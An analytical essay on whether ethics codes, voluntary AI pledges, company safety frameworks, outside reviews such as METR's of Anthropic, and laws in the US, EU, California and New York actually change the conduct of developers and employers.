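Most software engineers need no licence, so no board can stop them from working the way California's medical board stopped the fertility doctor Michael Kamrava. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The ACM can expel members who break the code, but developers don't have to be members to get a job.

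A code might still work by reminding people of their duties. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone faced 11 dilemmas, most of them taken from developers' online discussions, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, a developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

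Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, for either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers left out students who had barely looked at the material.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more on a question that split people evenly. On a dilemma about collecting users' data, 56% of participants who saw the code chose one of the options, compared with 42% of those who didn't. With 11 questions, a gap that size could easily arise by chance, but it could also be real. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics.

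McNamara and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on business students, which had also found no effect. They cite six other studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, so it is still unclear whether codes work in general.

A news story may have had more influence than the code. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written such software, and the other students were significantly more willing to. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, or may have recognised the expected answer. But these students also knew what had happened to Volkswagen, which by then had paid about $30 billion.

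### The 634 programmes

Organisations have also written many AI codes of their own. Gutierrez and Marchant at Arizona State University collected 634 AI soft law programmes published by the end of 2019, including company principles, government guidelines and private standards. *Soft law 2.0* describes how they recorded 14 characteristics of each programme and labelled its text with 93 themes and sub-themes. About 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Public bodies created 36% of them, so soft law is not only a way for industry to avoid government regulation.

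Only about 190 of the programmes (30%) publicly mention any way of enforcing or implementing their provisions. That figure overstates enforcement, because it counts internal arrangements such as company committees as well as outside checks. Customers can supply some of the missing enforcement through their contracts. Gutierrez argued in *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) that soft law standards can promote responsible buying of AI systems.

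The database records what programmes contain but not whether anyone obeyed them. It also stops three years before ChatGPT was released. For the companies that now lead the field, the best evidence on compliance comes from two sets of pledges made in 2023 and 2024.

### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to make eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, labeling AI-generated images and sound, and protecting model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left these commitments in place.

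In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all, and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. For example, companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children.

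Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six scored companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the scores they describe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and the other two companies that scored above zero must have met one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

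A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had little to protect. But the three leading companies published enough to earn most of the marks, which suggests that others could have said more without much risk.

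Other scores were too generous. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, but eight companies got full marks because they made no image or sound generators and so had nothing to label. Leaving out those marks lowers the overall average to about 50%.

It is harder to say whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Every company published its model's capabilities, for instance, but it would have done that anyway to attract customers. The seven that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal practices were already closer to the commitments.

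### The frameworks promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out how the company would assess severe risks from its most advanced models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

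| Company | First framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, just before the summit |
| Naver | Summer 2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) |

At least ten of the 16 had therefore published something by about the time of the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not. The Seoul promise can't explain the first three frameworks, but six companies published theirs within weeks of the deadline, which is good evidence that the date mattered. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, and a company without one would have looked bad in Paris. xAI had said it would finish its framework within three months but took about six, by which time the summit had ended and fewer people were paying attention.

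A company that publishes a framework chooses its own thresholds and can change them later. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if others continued. Both companies were describing the free-riding problem that King and Lenox blamed for the chemical industry's poor results. Six months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updates to two more of its thresholds, for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

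Companies have good reasons to revise their thresholds, since they wrote the first ones before they knew what their models would be able to do. But when a company sets its own thresholds, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it changed one because it learned something or because the old one was inconvenient.

### What outsiders could check at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders review its safety claims. In its August 2026 risk report, it concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed on balance that the risk was low, but mainly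 because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers read an internal version of the report, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have seen this evidence, which is a strong argument for outside review.

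But the reviewers had only the internal report. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but could not easily judge whether the evidence was accurate or complete, and they described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the process.

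Anthropic then gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space, starting on 15 October, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. It also gave up its veto over their risk analysis but kept the right to redact confidential information.

On 5 November, METR published two reviews based on closer access. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they affected its findings.

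The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contains a more important disagreement. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought the models of that time had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers learn that an informed outsider disputes the company's judgement about its own threshold, but no outside body has the job of deciding who is right.

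Giving the reviewers more access therefore meant that the public could see less of what the reviewers relied on. Nuclear operators accepted a similar trade-off with INPO, but INPO can go to the regulator, while METR's main sanction is to publish. Publishing has some effect. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report from February, it expected the company to change the public version in line with the review. Even so, Anthropic takes part voluntarily, and its rivals are not obliged to do the same.

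### Who can punish whom

The United States federal government still relies on developers' cooperation. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump wrote that the country refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities. According to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), two security agencies will use classified tests to identify these models and invite their developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out a mandatory licence or approval.

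Industry helped to shape the 30-day period. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Nobody can penalise a developer that refuses access. The order instead directs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not made it public by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

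The European Union combined a statute with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright law, and requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to do this. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

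This resembles English building law, where following official guidance counts in a builder's favour, and it carries the same danger that companies will treat the code as the whole of their duty. But the European code is addressed to a few large companies with expert staff, and a single regulator, the European Commission, can ask them for evidence. Since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

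California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, lets the state enforce a company's own framework. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a framework and report serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A company may rewrite its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

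This has apparently led to accusations but no penalties so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation and said its framework's wording was ambiguous. Before the Act, such a dispute would have been about a company's reputation, but now a court could have to decide what the framework means. That gives companies a reason to write clearly or to promise less.

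New York State's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to file a required report and making a false statement in one.

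| Rule | Who can punish | What for | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul pledges | Nobody directly | A misleading promise might count as deceptive business practice | None set |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nobody | Refusing access carries no penalty | None |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breaking the Act, whether or not the company signed the code | 3% of revenue or €15 million |
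| California Act | State attorney general | Failing to publish, report or follow its own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York State Act (from 2027) | State attorney general | Failing to report, or false statements | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty is $600 million in Europe, while in California it is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue. California's Act will therefore work mostly through publicity and the cost of being sued, unless the state finds many violations at once.

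The federal government may also oppose the state laws. The June order builds on one from December 2025 that aimed to override state AI laws with federal policy (Lathrop GPM, *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*, 2026). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but the Justice Department can challenge it in court.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed one of the first American laws on AI. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

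The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool passes 40 of every 100 men and 28 of every 100 women to the next stage, the rate for women is 70% of the rate for men. American regulators have long treated anything under 80% as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark. It also imposes no legal duty on an employer whose audit finds a disparity, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

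In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports. Another group of researchers found 19 in the law's first six months. Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to post anything, so the 95% without a report did not necessarily break the law.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's narrow interpretation, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several is outside the law, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. The table shows what the 18 audits would imply about compliance if different numbers of the 391 employers used a covered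 tool, assuming that every employer that posted an audit was required to.

| Share using a covered tool | Employers that had to post | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 391 | 5% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |
| 20% | 78 | 23% |
| 10% | 39 | 46% |
| 5% | 20 | 92% |

The evidence is therefore compatible with almost any compliance rate. An employer without a posted audit might have no such tool, have decided that its tool was exempt, have stopped using it to avoid the law, or be breaking the law. Some employers may have commissioned an audit and kept an unfavorable result private, because a published ratio of 70% could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination under other laws. The fine for not posting is at most $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of illegal use could cost about $546,500 in fines, but only if the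 city detected it.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one.

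This is better evidence of non-compliance than the count of 18 audits, because the two teams reviewed the same number of companies and reached very different results. It still doesn't give a citywide rate, because the 32 companies may not have been typical and the breaches were only potential. Confirming them would mean finding out how each employer used its tool.

The city also relied heavily on complaints, which suit this law badly because rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved unless the employer tells them. An employer that breaks the notice rule therefore also hides the evidence candidates would need to complain. In fertility medicine, by contrast, patients could see the result when a doctor ignored guidance on how many embryos to transfer.

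### The argument over pledges

New York City's experience supports the case for voluntary commitments. Marchant and other advocates of soft law argue mainly that it can be adopted quickly, and safety frameworks are a good example. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, the Seoul companies promised theirs in 2024, and in 2025 the European code and California's Act made such documents part of the law. Legislators could require a framework without much guesswork because several already existed. In 2021, when New York City's council was defining hiring tools, they would have had little to copy.

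Companies also object to a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI asked California in 2025 to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would avoid duplicated work but leave Californians depending on regulators they can't vote out. Anthropic supported the state's bill, arguing that without a legal duty to disclose, developers could cut back on safety programmes to compete. This is the best reason for a careful company to want a statute, because it already does the work that the law would require of its rivals.

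Wang and colleagues offer the most useful criticism because they describe what better pledges would look like. They recommend that a commitment state what evidence would show that a company has kept it, apply only to companies for which it makes sense, and let the public verify the result, for example through a report six months after signing. These recommendations would have fixed much of what was wrong with the White House pledges, but a company could still stop reporting when the news is bad.

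Statutes have an advantage here, even when officials enforce them poorly. New York City's law made one department responsible for enforcing it, so the comptroller could examine that department's work and ask for changes. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Nobody had the job of checking the White House pledges, and they were systematically assessed only because a few academics decided to do it.

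California's Act avoids one of the city's mistakes. It applies to developers above a set revenue that train models with more than a set amount of computing power, and both thresholds are much easier to check than whether a recruiter relied on a score. It also covers only a handful of companies, while New York has many thousands of employers. But the Act doesn't require an independent audit, so the attorney general will depend on what developers publish, the incidents they report and the employees who come forward, whom the Act protects from retaliation.
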